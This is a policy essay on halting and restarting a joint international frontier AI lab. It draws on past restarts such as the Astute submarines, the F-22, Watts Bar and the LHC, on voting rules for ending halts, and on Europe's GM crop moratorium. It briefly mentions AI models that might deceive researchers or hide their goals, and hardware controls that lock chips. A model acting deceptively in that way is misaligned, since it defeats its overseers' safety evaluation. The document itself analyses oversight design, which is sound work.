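### A joint lab without domestic rivals

If a joint lab were the only frontier developer in its member states, its closest rival would be outside the group, probably in China, and 6 to 12 months behind if present gaps persisted. The same six-week pause would use up a smaller share of its lead than it would for a lab with a domestic competitor a few months behind.

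The founders could also slow that rival down. They could keep the lab's best models off the market, so that outsiders had nothing new to distill. They could also protect the weights with the money and staff they no longer needed for competing products. MacAskill's proposed founders include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies supply much of the world's chipmaking equipment and advanced memory. Together with the United States, they could enforce export controls more tightly than any of them could alone.

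When one American company pauses today, the others keep working, so the country's lead over China hardly changes. If a joint lab with a monopoly paused, however, frontier development would stop in every member state, and all of them would lose ground to rivals. After restarting, the lab would also have no domestic competitor to learn from or hire from.

If every country capable of building frontier models joined a shared lab, none would lose a lead during a halt as long as all complied. The danger would then be that a member secretly prepared to resume development, as the Soviet Union did before resuming nuclear tests in 1961. The lab's founders could borrow from the safeguards the United States adopted with the 1963 test ban treaty and require the lab to be able to resume within a set period, such as 30 days, with an annual drill to test this. But outsiders may take that readiness as a sign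 that the lab is about to restart.

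## What it cost to restart other stopped programs

An annual drill could test whether a joint lab can resume within 30 days, but not what a restart after a long halt would cost. No frontier AI program has restarted after a long halt, so the closest evidence comes from programs that build or run large machines. Some restarted after two or three years with few problems. Others needed almost twice the money they had asked for, or never restarted.

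### Choosing what to compare with

The same restart can seem to take a little work or a lot, depending on what it is compared with. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, 1993), a study from the research institute RAND, examined eleven American aircraft and missile programs that manufacturers had restarted or seriously considered restarting. On average, the first unit built after a restart took about half as much production labor as the original first unit. One-time work, such as setting up the tools again, took about 10 percent of the hours it had taken originally.

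This comparison makes the loss look small because it measures the restart against a time when nobody had built the aircraft before. Suppose a factory stopped after building 100 aircraft. On an 80 percent learning curve, the last one would have taken about 23 percent as many hours as the first. If the first aircraft after the restart takes 52 percent as many, the average in Birkler's data, it needs 2.3 times as much labor as the last one before the stop.

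The budget for the restart is also a poor baseline. An overrun may reflect an unrealistic budget, and a restart that stays within budget may still cost far more than continuing the program would have.

A restarted program is best compared with the same program if it had never stopped. RAND (2008) did this for the F-22, the US Air Force's most advanced fighter, by comparing three ways of building the same 75 extra aircraft: closing the production line and reopening it, slowing it down, or continuing at full speed.

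The comparison should also include the money a halt saves. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year and halts for the second of three years. During the halt, it still pays $6 billion for staff, leases and security. In the third year, it spends an extra $2 billion on hiring and repairs and gets only 80 percent of its usual work done.

| | Lab continues | Lab halts for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the three years | $30 billion | $28 billion |
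| Work done in the three years | 3 years' worth | 1.8 years' worth |
| Spending to finish three years' worth of work | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| Time to finish it | 3 years | 4.2 years |

The halt saves $2 billion over the three years but adds $10 billion to the cost of doing the same amount of work: $6 billion for the idle year, $2 billion for the restart and $2 billion for the slow year afterward. An electricity company that does not need a new reactor yet may care most about the savings. A lab in a race would care more about the 1.2 years it loses, which it cannot recover by spending more.

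Few real programs publish all of these figures. The sums they do publish are usually overruns or restart budgets, which show only part of what a restart cost.

### When skills and suppliers have gone

Britain had built nuclear submarines at Barrow-in-Furness for three decades when the Cold War ended and the government put off replacing its attack submarines. According to a 2011 RAND study, employment at the yard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000 by the time the replacement, the Astute class, eventually followed. The yard had stayed open by building surface ships, but these are much simpler and kept only some of the submarine skills in use. RAND also reports that many suppliers had left the industry, so parts that the planners expected to reuse from older submarines were no longer available.

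How long people went without practice depended on their jobs. Nearly eight years passed between laying the last keel of the previous class, in February 1993, and laying the first Astute's. The yard had not tested a new submarine for about ten years, or the first of a new class for almost 17, and nobody there had designed one for almost 20. The same would happen on a smaller scale in an AI lab, where someone who works only on the last weeks of a large run may go without practice for much longer than the official halt.

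In March 1997 the Ministry of Defence signed a £2.4 billion contract for the design, the first three submarines and several years of support. By 2009 the expected cost was £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, above the original price, and the first boat was 57 months late. It joined the navy in August 2010. From 2003 onward, about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, helped rescue the design. Britain could get this help because the United States had kept designing submarines while Britain waited.

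The Air Force had planned much more carefully for a possible restart of F-22 production. In 2009 the Defense Department decided to end production at 187 aircraft, although the Air Force had originally wanted 381. The last F-22 left the factory in late 2011. RAND's *Retaining F-22A Tooling* estimated that keeping every special tool, rather than just those needed for repairs, would add a one-time cost of $17 million and very little each year after that. About 95 percent of the tools survived, many of them at an Army depot in California.

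In 2016 Congress asked what a restart would cost. The Air Force finished its answer late that year and sent it to Congress in 2017. Rogoway and Trevithick (2018), in *Here’s The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret*, published the estimate, which put the start-up cost at $9.9 billion over five years:

| Start-up item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning four subsystems | $5.77 billion | 58% |
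| Additional government costs | $1.50 billion | 15% |
| Approving suppliers and materials again | $1.22 billion | 12% |
| Other restart costs | $1.16 billion | 12% |
| Refurbishing the tools | $0.23 billion | 2% |

The stored tools would therefore have solved only a small part of the problem. Nobody made the aircraft's radar or engine any more, its software needed replacing, and the Air Force allowed for a fourth subsystem in case of surprises. The factories were gone or had switched to other work, such as building the newer F-35.

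The Air Force expected 194 new aircraft to cost between $206 million and $216 million each, compared with an average of $137 million for the last 60 of the original run, or roughly $150 million in 2016 money. On this basis, the restart would have added about $60 million to the price of each aircraft and another $51 million for its share of the start-up costs, or about $21 billion in all. That probably overstates the cost of stopping, because the two prices may not cover the same items, the new aircraft would have had better electronics, and a line that had kept running would have needed some of those upgrades too.

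The Air Force also had a reason to make the restart look expensive, because it feared losing money for the F-35. Its assessment cost only about $37,000, relied heavily on an older RAND study, and did not consider whether the F-22 could share parts or suppliers with the F-35. Rogoway and Trevithick think the assessment's conclusion was largely settled in advance. In 2017 Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson put the initial work at $7 billion to $10 billion and said there were no plans to go ahead, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*.

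### Reactors that waited

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, began building two reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee in the early 1970s. Shortly before the first was due to receive its license in 1985, inspectors found many faults. The federal nuclear regulator, the NRC, demanded a plan to fix them, and TVA suspended work on the second reactor with its main structures and cooling pipes in place. TVA resumed work on the first reactor in 1990 and started it up in 1996. It left the second idle and wrote off the $1.72 billion it had spent on it, as World Nuclear News' *US reactor gets go-ahead for completion* reports.

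Construction resumed in October 2007. A study for TVA had judged the reactor 60 percent complete and estimated that finishing it would take five years and $2.5 billion. The US government's energy statistics office, the EIA, puts the final cost at $4.7 billion. The reactor entered commercial service in October 2016, four years after the original target.

The $2.2 billion overrun measures the error in the estimate. The long stop itself probably added less. If the first 60 percent cost $1.7 billion, the other 40 percent would have cost about $1.1 billion at the same rate, or roughly $3.4 billion after adjusting for the tripling of consumer prices. The final bill was about $1.3 billion more than that. This calculation is crude, and it overstates the cost of the stop if the reactor was less complete than the study reported.

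TVA did get a useful plant. Times Free Press' *Watts Bar cost rises but new reactor expected online by June* noted that, excluding what TVA had spent before 1985, the plant cost far less to finish than other companies were paying for new reactors. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to restart, since nobody can recover the earlier spending, but it does not show that stopping was cheap.

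A third TVA reactor suggests that a long gap need not lead to a large overrun. TVA shut down Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama in 1985 and restarted it in May 2007, after a five-year project that cost about $1.8 billion and stayed close to its schedule and budget. Watts Bar 2 had an equally long gap and the same owner and regulator. But Browns Ferry 1 had already produced electricity for years, so its engineers were repairing a complete plant, while those at Watts Bar 2 had to find out how much of the plant was missing.

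Palisades, in Michigan, was also a complete, working plant when its owner, Entergy, closed it for good in May 2022. The buyer, Holtec, was supposed to dismantle it and removed the fuel within weeks, but soon afterward decided to try to reopen it. Holtec had kept a little over 200 of about 600 staff, and the plant's operating license was originally due to run until 2031. The federal government offered a loan of up to $1.52 billion and Michigan added $300 million in grants. These sums give some idea of the cost of reopening the plant but are not a final total.

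Holtec had hoped to restart the reactor by the end of 2025. One of the larger repairs was to the steam generators, where inspectors found damage to many of the thin tubes that carry hot water from the reactor. Holtec did not finish the last major project until mid-2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026). In September a fuel assembly tipped over during loading, and Holtec had a special machine designed and built in two weeks to retrieve it. Combs (2026) reported in *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* that the regulator let the restart continue despite findings about safety in the plant's work environment.

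By November 30, 2026, all 204 fuel assemblies were in place and the reactor was closed up, but it had not started (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). Holtec still had to test the control and safety systems and heat the plant in stages. A month earlier, the US Energy Secretary had predicted a restart before the end of the year (Combs, *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year*, 2026). If Palisades does restart, it will be the first American reactor to return after its owner had closed it for dismantling. Holtec expects it to run for at least 30 more years, so even a two-year delay would use up only a small part of its remaining life.

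### Programs that kept paying their people

NASA stopped flying the Space Shuttle twice. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, the agency redesigned the faulty joints in the booster rockets and flew again in September 1988, 32 months after the accident and more than a year after its first target date. After the loss of Columbia in February 2003, NASA didn't fly the shuttle again for 30 months. On the first flight back, in July 2005, the shuttle shed a large piece of insulating foam, the same kind of fault that had destroyed Columbia, and NASA waited another year before the next flight.

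When NASA grounded the Shuttle after the Challenger and Columbia accidents, it kept its remaining spacecraft, its launch site and most of its skilled workforce. Engineers worked on the repairs while crews trained in simulators. The Shuttle flew another 110 missions after Challenger, 22 of them after Columbia.

NASA was spending roughly $4 billion a year on the Shuttle after the Columbia accident, so keeping it ready to fly during the 30 months it was grounded cost about $10 billion. The repairs and new safety measures cost more than $1 billion. That second figure alone understates the cost of the restart, because NASA paid for most of it through the standby budget.

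The accidents also had effects that NASA could not reverse by flying again. In August 1986 President Reagan ended most commercial satellite launches on the Shuttle, and the European rocket Ariane took much of that business. The American military moved most of its satellites to other rockets. The Shuttle flew nine times in 1985 and never again flew that many times in a year. In January 2004, while the fleet was still on the ground, President Bush announced that NASA would retire it after finishing the International Space Station. The accidents gave politicians strong reasons for these decisions, so the pauses alone do not explain them.

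CERN deliberately shuts down its largest particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, so that engineers can repair and improve equipment they cannot reach while it is running. It was shut from February 2013 until April 2015, and again from December 2018 until April 2022. CERN scheduled a third long shutdown from mid-2026 to 2030.

CERN is the closest of these cases to a joint lab, because it belongs to more than 20 states that share its costs. The states continue to pay during a shutdown. Staff who normally operate the accelerator help rebuild it, and thousands of physicists analyze data from the previous run. CERN put the cost of the first shutdown at about 150 million Swiss francs, which is modest compared with its annual budget of more than 1 billion francs.

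CERN restarted its smaller accelerators in 2014, months before the large collider. The collider's magnets had warmed up during the shutdown. To prepare them for higher energies, engineers had to raise the current until a magnet failed safely, cool it, and try again, which they did more than 150 times. The collider produced about 23 inverse femtobarns (a unit of collision data) in 2012, only about 4 in 2015, and about 40 in 2016. The collisions after the restart also had much higher energy.

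The second shutdown ended about a year late, largely because of the pandemic. CERN kept its lead despite the delay because nobody was close to overtaking it. The main American competitor had closed in 2011, and Congress had canceled the Superconducting Super Collider long before. An AI lab that spent a year improving its equipment would come back to stronger rivals, even if its restart went as well as CERN's.

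### What separates the two groups

| Program | Gap | What remained | Money | Delay and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astute | Almost 8 years between keels | The yard and under a quarter of its staff | £1.35 billion over contract | Almost 5 years late, in service |
| F-22 | About 5 years before the estimate | Most tools, but few plants or suppliers | $9.9 billion to start up | No restart |
| Watts Bar 2 | 22 years | An unfinished reactor | $4.7 billion to finish | 4 years late, in service |
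| Palisades | 4.5 years so far | A complete plant and about a third of its staff | Public loan of up to $1.52 billion | About a year late so far, not yet running |
| Shuttle, 2003 | 30 months | Three spacecraft, most staff and the budget | Over $1 billion, plus about $10 billion of standby spending | Over a year late, 22 more missions |
| Collider, 2013 | 26 months | The machine, its staff and its funding | About 150 million francs | Close to schedule, with higher energy |

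The restarts that went well had shorter gaps, but time alone does not explain the difference. Browns Ferry 1 restarted smoothly after 22 years. Among Birkler's aircraft programs, longer gaps had no clear effect on the labor needed per aircraft, though they seemed to raise one-time costs. The manufacturers thought that most of a factory's eventual loss of know-how happens in the first year or two. If that is also true of AI labs, the second year of a halt would harm their skills less than the first.

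The intention to restart may matter more. NASA and CERN never meant to give up their machines, so they kept paying the people who would restart them. Britain's shipyard at Barrow had no new submarine to build for several years, and the US Defense Department had decided to end F-22 production. Neither Britain nor the Defense Department was trying to keep a complete team in place. A lab that pauses for safety would start in CERN's position, but it could end up in Barrow's if its funders lost interest after six months.

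New designs explain a good part of the bad results. The Astute began as a modest update of an older submarine, with new designs planned for only four of its 13 major systems, but ten ended up new or heavily modified. The builders were also using three-dimensional design software on a submarine for the first time, and it raised costs instead of lowering them as expected. Even an experienced team would have struggled with some of this.

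However, the effect of a new design is hard to separate from that of the gap before it. The F-22s planned for the restart were meant to be much the same aircraft, but redesign made up 58 percent of the start-up bill because parts had gone out of production during the gap. A restart can also be expensive without a new design. Watts Bar 2 used an old one and still cost almost twice its estimate.

New safety rules look less important, at least at Watts Bar. Cybersecurity rules and rules that followed the 2011 Fukushima accident accounted for the main part of a $125 million cost increase late in the project, according to World Nuclear News' *Watts Bar 2 final completion cost approved*. The whole increase was about 6 percent of the total overrun, although earlier rule changes may have added more. BAE Systems, which took over the Barrow yard in 1999, blamed nuclear regulators for higher costs there.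 RAND found that the regulators' principles had not changed, but that the yard had to document many more hazards than before.

The evidence for poor management is stronger. TVA was supposed to base its first estimate for Watts Bar 2 on site inspections, but staff had not completed them. Mike Skaggs, who led the later review, told reporters that "management was misaligned, and planning was poor" (Power Magazine). TVA's inspector general came to a similar view in an audit, *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Unit 2 Project Set-Up and Management Issues*.

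At Barrow, the government tried to save money by handing its responsibilities to a contractor that had never designed a submarine. The government cut its staff at the yard from 50 to four. The contractor reduced its reserve for problems from £451 million to £133 million to lower the price. It was also paid for installing pipes and cables, so the yard put them in before the design was ready and later had to rip many of them out.

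Some of these mistakes probably happened because experienced people had left, but others did not. The yard's staff still knew enough to recognize that the winning bid was unrealistic, but they had been part of the losing team, and the competition's rules kept them from seeing the bid until the government had signed the contract. A halted lab could make the same kind of mistake if it planned its restart without asking the engineers who would have to carry it out.

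RAND argues that the government should have compared the cost of continuous work with the cost of rebuilding, and budgeted for rebuilding. It does not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap at any price. Paying several thousand people to stay ready for eight years might well have cost more than £1.35 billion. At a hypothetical £50,000 a year each, 3,500 people would have cost £1.4 billion over that period.

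### Preparing before the stop

A program that might restart can save a lot of money by closing carefully. Birkler gives the example of the B-1 bomber, which President Carter canceled in 1977 and President Reagan revived in 1981. Its manufacturer, Rockwell, had spent about $10 million of its own money to store special tools, and estimated that this saved about $1 billion when production began. Rockwell had good reason to overstate the saving, but even a tenth of that amount would be large.

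Tools are only one of the things worth keeping. The manufacturers gave Birkler a list of 40 items that would help in a restart, such as drawings, test procedures, supplier lists and production plans. They considered 26 essential, and only three of those were expensive to store. One large company assigned 50 to 75 people to preserve such material for about 18 months. Another 25 followed the last aircraft through the factory, filmed the difficult steps and noted every difference between the written plan and what workers did.

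An AI lab could do something similar with its last large training run before a planned halt. This would take less work than in a factory because the lab already records most of what happens, so engineers could concentrate on explaining the decisions that the records leave out. After an emergency halt, they would have to explain those decisions from memory, before anyone left.

Companies do not always want to preserve a closed line. Storage costs money, and no customer is paying for it. Birkler also found that some manufacturers had a reason to make a restart impossible, because the old aircraft might compete with a new one. In *Ending F-22A Production* (2010), Younossi, Brancato and colleagues warned that closing the F-22 line without investing in its key capabilities would make a restart expensive and difficult. The Air Force then paid to store the tools. Keeping hundreds of suppliers ready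 as well would have been harder and cost far more.

A small amount of continuing work may not be enough either. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States tried to quickly increase production of Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, but it lacked skilled workers and some parts were obsolete. War on the Rocks reports that the Javelin anti-tank missile had similar trouble, although American and foreign orders had kept its production line open. By contrast, output of a guided artillery rocket rose by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024. The government had bought large numbers of the rocket before the war, and the program had stockpiled computer chips and invested in producing the rocket's motor.

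This suggests that a few people doing small training runs might preserve a halted lab's methods but not its ability to return quickly to full size. For that, the lab would also need contracts for chips and power, and a way to bring in many staff. A joint lab could write these arrangements into its founding agreement, but it would have to pay for them even if it never used them. NASA's experience suggests that staying on standby could cost much more than restarting.

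### How far the comparison reaches

These programs make restarts look cheaper than they would be for an average stopped program, because owners restart programs when they expect the result to be worth the cost and leave the others stopped. Nobody tried to revive the Super Collider, for instance, so nobody knows what it would have cost. The F-22 figure may be too high, since the Air Force feared that a restart would take money from the F-35.

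Birkler's results have a similar weakness. The companies in that study could hire trained workers from a large aircraft industry that was still busy. Birkler warned that a restart might be much harder if the whole industry declined and a generation of skilled workers scattered. A lab that paused alone would have a busy industry around it, but that industry would also compete for its staff. If every developer halted for a long time, few people anywhere would have recent experience of large training runs.

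Most of the cases also involve physical objects, which can make a restart harder or easier than it would be for an AI lab. Engineers can copy a training run exactly, but a reactor corrodes and a supplier may destroy its molds. Physical processes can also be very hard to reproduce, as American engineers found when they struggled to make the warhead material Fogbank again. But a submarine yard with the right staff and drawings can build something useful even if it is five years late. Britain still needed attack submarines in 2010, and no other country was going to supply them.

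Few of these programs used technology that changed as fast as AI. Palisades first produced power in 1971 and can still compete in 2026 after expensive repairs. The F-22 program is closer to an AI lab's situation. Its radar and engine went out of production within a few years, and redesigning them, the software and one other subsystem would have taken more than half of the start-up budget. AI researchers replace their methods all the time, so a redesign would be less unusual for them than for an aircraft factory. But while a paused lab caught up on the changes it had missed, the labs that had kept working would be making new ones.

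## Votes to resume and halts that outlast their purpose

Even if a lab keeps its staff, chips and records ready for a restart, it can stay shut because the people who govern it can't agree to reopen it. In a joint lab, the voting thresholds for stopping and resuming determine how few members can keep it closed.

### Nine equal members

Suppose nine governments run a lab with one vote each. Any three can halt it, and six must agree to resume. Once a halt begins, any four members can prolong it indefinitely, because the other five are one vote short of the six needed to resume. In general, if a lab has N members and resuming takes r votes, any N − r + 1 members can prevent a restart.

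The low threshold for halting makes a lasting restart even harder. If six members vote to resume, the other three can call a new halt the next day. In practice, then, a restart lasts only if at least seven members accept it.

A different problem can arise when stopping also takes a majority. Suppose a body has N members, and it takes s votes to stop and r votes to resume. If s + r is greater than N + 1, a halt can continue with less support than it took to start, a form of hysteresis caused by the voting rule alone. For example, suppose nine governments oversee a lab, and stopping takes five votes while resuming takes six. Five governments halt the lab over a worrying test result, the researchers fix the fault, and one of the five changes its mind. Five governments now want to resume, but the other four can keep the lab shut, even though four votes would not have been enough to close it.

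The founders could instead let each halt lapse on a set date unless enough members renew it.

| Votes to stop | How the halt ends | Members who can continue it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Six vote to resume | 4 |
| 5 | Six vote to resume | 4 |
| 5 | Seven vote to resume | 3 |
| 3 | It lapses unless five renew it | 5 |
| 3 | It lapses unless six renew it | 6 |

If all nine members vote, requiring five votes to renew a halt has the same effect as requiring five votes to end it. But abstentions help prolong the halt if ending it requires five votes, and help end it if renewing it requires five.

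Suppose each member independently has a 60 percent chance of wanting to resume. A single vote would then end the halt 48 percent of the time if resuming takes six votes, and 73 percent of the time if renewing the halt takes five. If members formed a fresh opinion every three months, even the six-vote rule would end the halt within a year 93 percent of the time. But governments often hold the same position for years, and repeated votes under that rule won't end the halt if the same four members refuse each time.

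Members might oppose resuming for reasons unrelated to the original danger. One may have a national AI program that benefits from the delay, another may prefer not to pay its contribution, and a third may want a data center in return for its vote. If five of the nine members want to resume and need a sixth vote, they can bargain with whichever of the other four asks for least. Under a unanimity rule, they would have to satisfy all four.

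### Who could halt MacAskill's lab

MacAskill's plan for Forethought also has nine founders, but the United States holds 52 percent of the votes and the other eight share only 15 percent. Another 10 percent is reserved for countries in good standing, including non-members that agree not to train frontier models. Countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries get votes. The thresholds below assume that countries buy all 23 percent.

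| Rule | Who can halt or restart the lab | Who can block a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Two thirds of votes | The United States with partners holding 14.7 percent | The United States alone, or others holding more than 33.3 percent |
| Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The same, if at least five of the partners are founders | The same, or any four founders |

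Under all three rules, the other members cannot act without the United States, because together they have only 48 percent of the vote. The United States and the other eight founders together have 67 percent, barely two thirds. If one of those eight refused, the United States would probably need votes from outside the founding group to reach two thirds.

Halting and resuming work are not on the draft treaty's list of major decisions. The list may not be complete, since it begins with "include". On a plain reading, though, starting or ending a halt needs only a simple majority, so the United States could do either alone. The other founders could not halt a dangerous training run by voting, even if all eight agreed.

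Another clause in the treaty could change this by requiring the lab to follow a responsible scaling policy, which ties further development to safety measures and needs two thirds of the votes to pass. If the policy stopped training at a certain capability level until safeguards were ready, a halt could begin without a vote. The United States would then presumably need two thirds of the votes to change the policy.

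The treaty requires two thirds of "vote share" without saying whether shares that carry no votes count toward the total. If they don't, the United States could sometimes pass major decisions alone. Its 52 percent is slightly more than two thirds of the 77 percent that countries hold before anyone buys the last 23 percent. The same would be true if companies and individuals bought the whole 23 percent. The summary of the plan also requires the consent of two thirds of the founders, which would prevent this, but the treaty text omits that condition.

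The treaty text also omits the kill switches, so it has no rule for what happens after a member uses one. If any founder can use its switch alone and as often as it likes, the lab can keep running after a restart only if all nine accept it. A vote by the United States would not help unless someone could also disable the switch.

MacAskill's plan for protecting the weights might also make it harder to resume. If the technology allows it, the lab would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Computers lose their working memory when the power goes off, so the lab might need six founders to agree again before it could reload the model. Four founders could then keep it locked, as in the example with equal votes, even if together they held only 7 or 8 percent of the votes.

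### When no one can write the safety case

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving a board of technical experts the final decision on a long pause. The proposal doesn't specify the board's size, but it models the board partly on two American nuclear safety bodies with five seats each. On a board of five, a two-thirds rule would require four votes, so two members could prevent a restart.

The proposal also does not state what happens by default when a vote falls short. If extending a pause takes senior approval, a pause presumably ends when nobody approves more time, yet resuming is also supposed to need a supermajority. If three of the five members want to resume and two want to extend the pause, neither side has enough votes, so the pause could either end or continue.

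Even a unanimous board could not resume development without an adequate safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's, and that nobody knows how long the necessary research will take. Hastings-Woodhouse still wants the project to keep strictly to the standard, and concludes that pauses are "likely to be necessary". Their length would depend mainly on scientific progress.

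The standard for resuming can greatly affect how long a pause lasts. American nuclear regulators require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Showing this from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 30,000 years of reactor operation without a meltdown, so designers instead calculate the risk from the known ways parts fail. AI researchers have no comparably reliable way to calculate the chance that a model will deceive them, so a board that asked for a similar number might wait a very long time.

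A halt could also stop the research needed to end it. This would happen if researchers could only learn to detect deception by studying more capable models, and the board wouldn't allow anyone to train one without a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the board approve a model for some internal uses and not others. The board could similarly approve training one model for safety experiments in an isolated data center. That might allow the research to continue, though the board would have to accept some risk before it had the full safety case.

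### Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops

From 1998 to 2004, a minority of European governments stopped approvals of new genetically modified (GM) crops. When governments disagreed about a crop, a committee of their representatives voted on it. BioWorld reported that approval required 62 of the 87 votes, so 26 were enough to block it. The committee approved no GM plants after March 1998.

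In June 1999, France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would have new authorizations of GM products suspended until the European Union had rules on labeling and tracing them. Together they had 30 votes. Seven other governments declared that they would authorize nothing until someone demonstrated "no adverse effect" on health or the environment, according to Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither statement. A European Commission spokesman told The Independent that there "isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products".

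The governments never formally adopted a moratorium, so there was no legal text to expire or be repealed. They also added to their conditions over time. By 2000 the French environment minister was asking for rules on who would pay for damage, according to a chronology in GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004), and BioWorld reported that the other four governments took up the same demand.

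Stricter rules on releasing GM organisms took effect in October 2002. The European Commission said it had created the conditions for approvals to restart, but EU governments did not agree. GMWatch's *EU member states refuse to reconsider the moratorium* reports that the companies behind 13 pending applications had to withdraw them and apply again. Also in October, agriculture ministers failed to agree on separate rules for GM food and animal feed, and the moratorium continued (Bower, 2002, *EU agriculture ministers fail to reach an agreement*).

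Bt11, an insect-resistant sweet corn, finally ended the moratorium. Its developer had applied in February 1999, and the EU's scientific committee judged it as safe as ordinary corn in April 2002. *Proposed Council Decision authorising the placing on the market of sweet corn* (Times Higher Education, 2004) records the December 2003 vote as 33 in favor and 29 against, with 25 abstaining. Abstaining had the same effect as voting against. If the moratorium had instead needed a majority of 44 votes to continue, the same vote would have ended it.

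The file passed to the Council, where national ministers vote. In April 2004 six countries were in favor, six were against and three abstained, according to Times Higher Education's *GM corn close to coming into EU* (2004). The supporters had 35 votes, still far short of the 62 they needed. But under the rules, the Commission could decide if the Council reached no decision within three months. On May 19 the Commission approved the corn for import and sale, Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004) reports. This approval ended the moratorium, even though the moratorium's opponents had never won a vote.

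The Commission had held a similar power under the older rules but had not used it to end the deadlock. By 2004 it could cite new labeling laws, and the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The industry's European association called the approval "a step forward, but not really a very big one", because it did not allow anyone to grow the corn in Europe (Scott, in *Euro GM moratorium ends*).

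In September 2006, more than two years after the first new approval, a WTO panel ruled that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, despite the EU's denials, and that it had caused "undue delay". The delays affected 24 of the 27 products in the complaint, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains that the panel told the EU to correct the moratorium only "if, and to the extent that" it still existed, partly because governments might bring it back.

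Some of the halts continued at the national level. In June 2005 the Council voted to let Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg keep their restrictions on eight products the EU had already authorized (Times Higher Education, *Council's refusal to lift national restrictions casts doubt over GMO rules*, 2005). The WTO panel later found that the national bans in its case lacked a proper risk assessment.

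European GM crop research shrank, with notifications of field trials in the EU falling from about 150 a year in 1991–2001 (1,687 in total) to about 50 a year in 2002–2018 (868 in total), according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*. *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* reports that by 2017, farmers in 24 countries were growing GM crops on 190 million hectares. The EU has authorized more than 60 types of GM crop for import, but *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* finds that shops in most EU countries carry almost no labeled GM food.

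The moratorium was only one cause of this decline. Activists destroyed field trials, the permanent rules remained strict, and many consumers did not want the products. Public distrust had also helped bring about the moratorium. The case still shows that lifting a halt may not bring an industry back, particularly if the reasons people supported the halt are still there.

### Is a lasting halt a failure?

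Critics of an indefinite AI pause fear that governments would extend a temporary pause by default. If the main worry is that a model might hide its intentions, no test can strictly prove that the model is safe, so there will always be a reason to wait. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany ordered its seven oldest nuclear reactors offline for three months. None of them reopened, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023.

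The critics also expect a pause to do more harm the longer it lasts. As chips and training methods improve, dangerous training gets cheaper, so governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, perhaps with very intrusive surveillance. People would wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. Capability would also jump further once developers could use the better chips, which might make governments more afraid to end the pause.

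Some moratoriums end quickly. Biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and agreed on safety rules at a conference the following February, which let most of the work resume. The hazard they had in mind was fairly definite, and they could reduce it with known measures, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria. An AI halt over a security flaw might end in a similar way, but a halt over the possibility that a model has hidden goals probably would not.

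On the other side, Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of AI systems more powerful than people would be irreversible, so the developer should have to show that continuing is safe. The project should even be ready to give up its goal of building AGI quickly. On this view, a halt that lasts because nobody can make the safety case has not outlasted its purpose.

Some supporters of a pause describe it as temporary. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include a member of the campaign group PauseAI, proposes a global "pause button" for training runs above a certain amount of computing power. It also proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, because better algorithms will let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. Most revisions would therefore probably lower the limit, so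 a pause that began with only the largest runs could gradually cover more research.

The two sides disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether researchers could ever produce convincing evidence of safety. If the danger is great, years of delay may be worth it. But the critics are right that a condition no evidence could meet amounts to a permanent ban. Governments that want a permanent ban should say so when they vote. Otherwise staff and funders will wait for a restart that may never happen.

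### Expiry dates, renewals and criteria

An expiry date reverses the default, so members who want to continue a halt have to win a vote. It also gives staff a provisional restart date. Its main weakness is that the lab may resume while the danger remains, only because members are divided or one of them delays the vote. An expiry date also achieves little if three members can call a new halt as soon as the old one lapses. The founders could require five votes for a second halt on the same grounds, but then someone has to decide whether the evidence offered for it is really new.

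The drafters also have to specify whether the halt or the permission to compute expires. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces rules agreed between states. All of the approving states would have to sign each new set of rules, which might expire after three months. If nobody replaced or extended those rules, the chips would lock. Disagreement among the states would therefore stop the work, whereas under an expiring halt it would let the work resume.

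To keep one state from using its veto to coerce the others, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules. But if only three powers had to sign, two of them could threaten the third. If a single signature were enough, one state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old, looser ones for its own data centers. They also consider letting every major power keep its veto, on the grounds that AI development could endanger everyone and should need everyone's consent. Their compromise is a fallback that would still allow small computations, and perhaps most uses other than AI research, when an agreement lapses. The equivalent for a halted lab would be permission to run existing models and safety experiments regardless of the vote.

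Regular renewal votes make members look at the evidence again, but they can become routine. To make that less likely, the founders could require more votes for each extension. Three members might start a three-month halt, but extending it to six months would take five votes, to nine months six, and to a year seven. Five members could then keep the lab shut for only six months. But if the danger lasted longer, they would need to convince more governments just as the halt was becoming more expensive.

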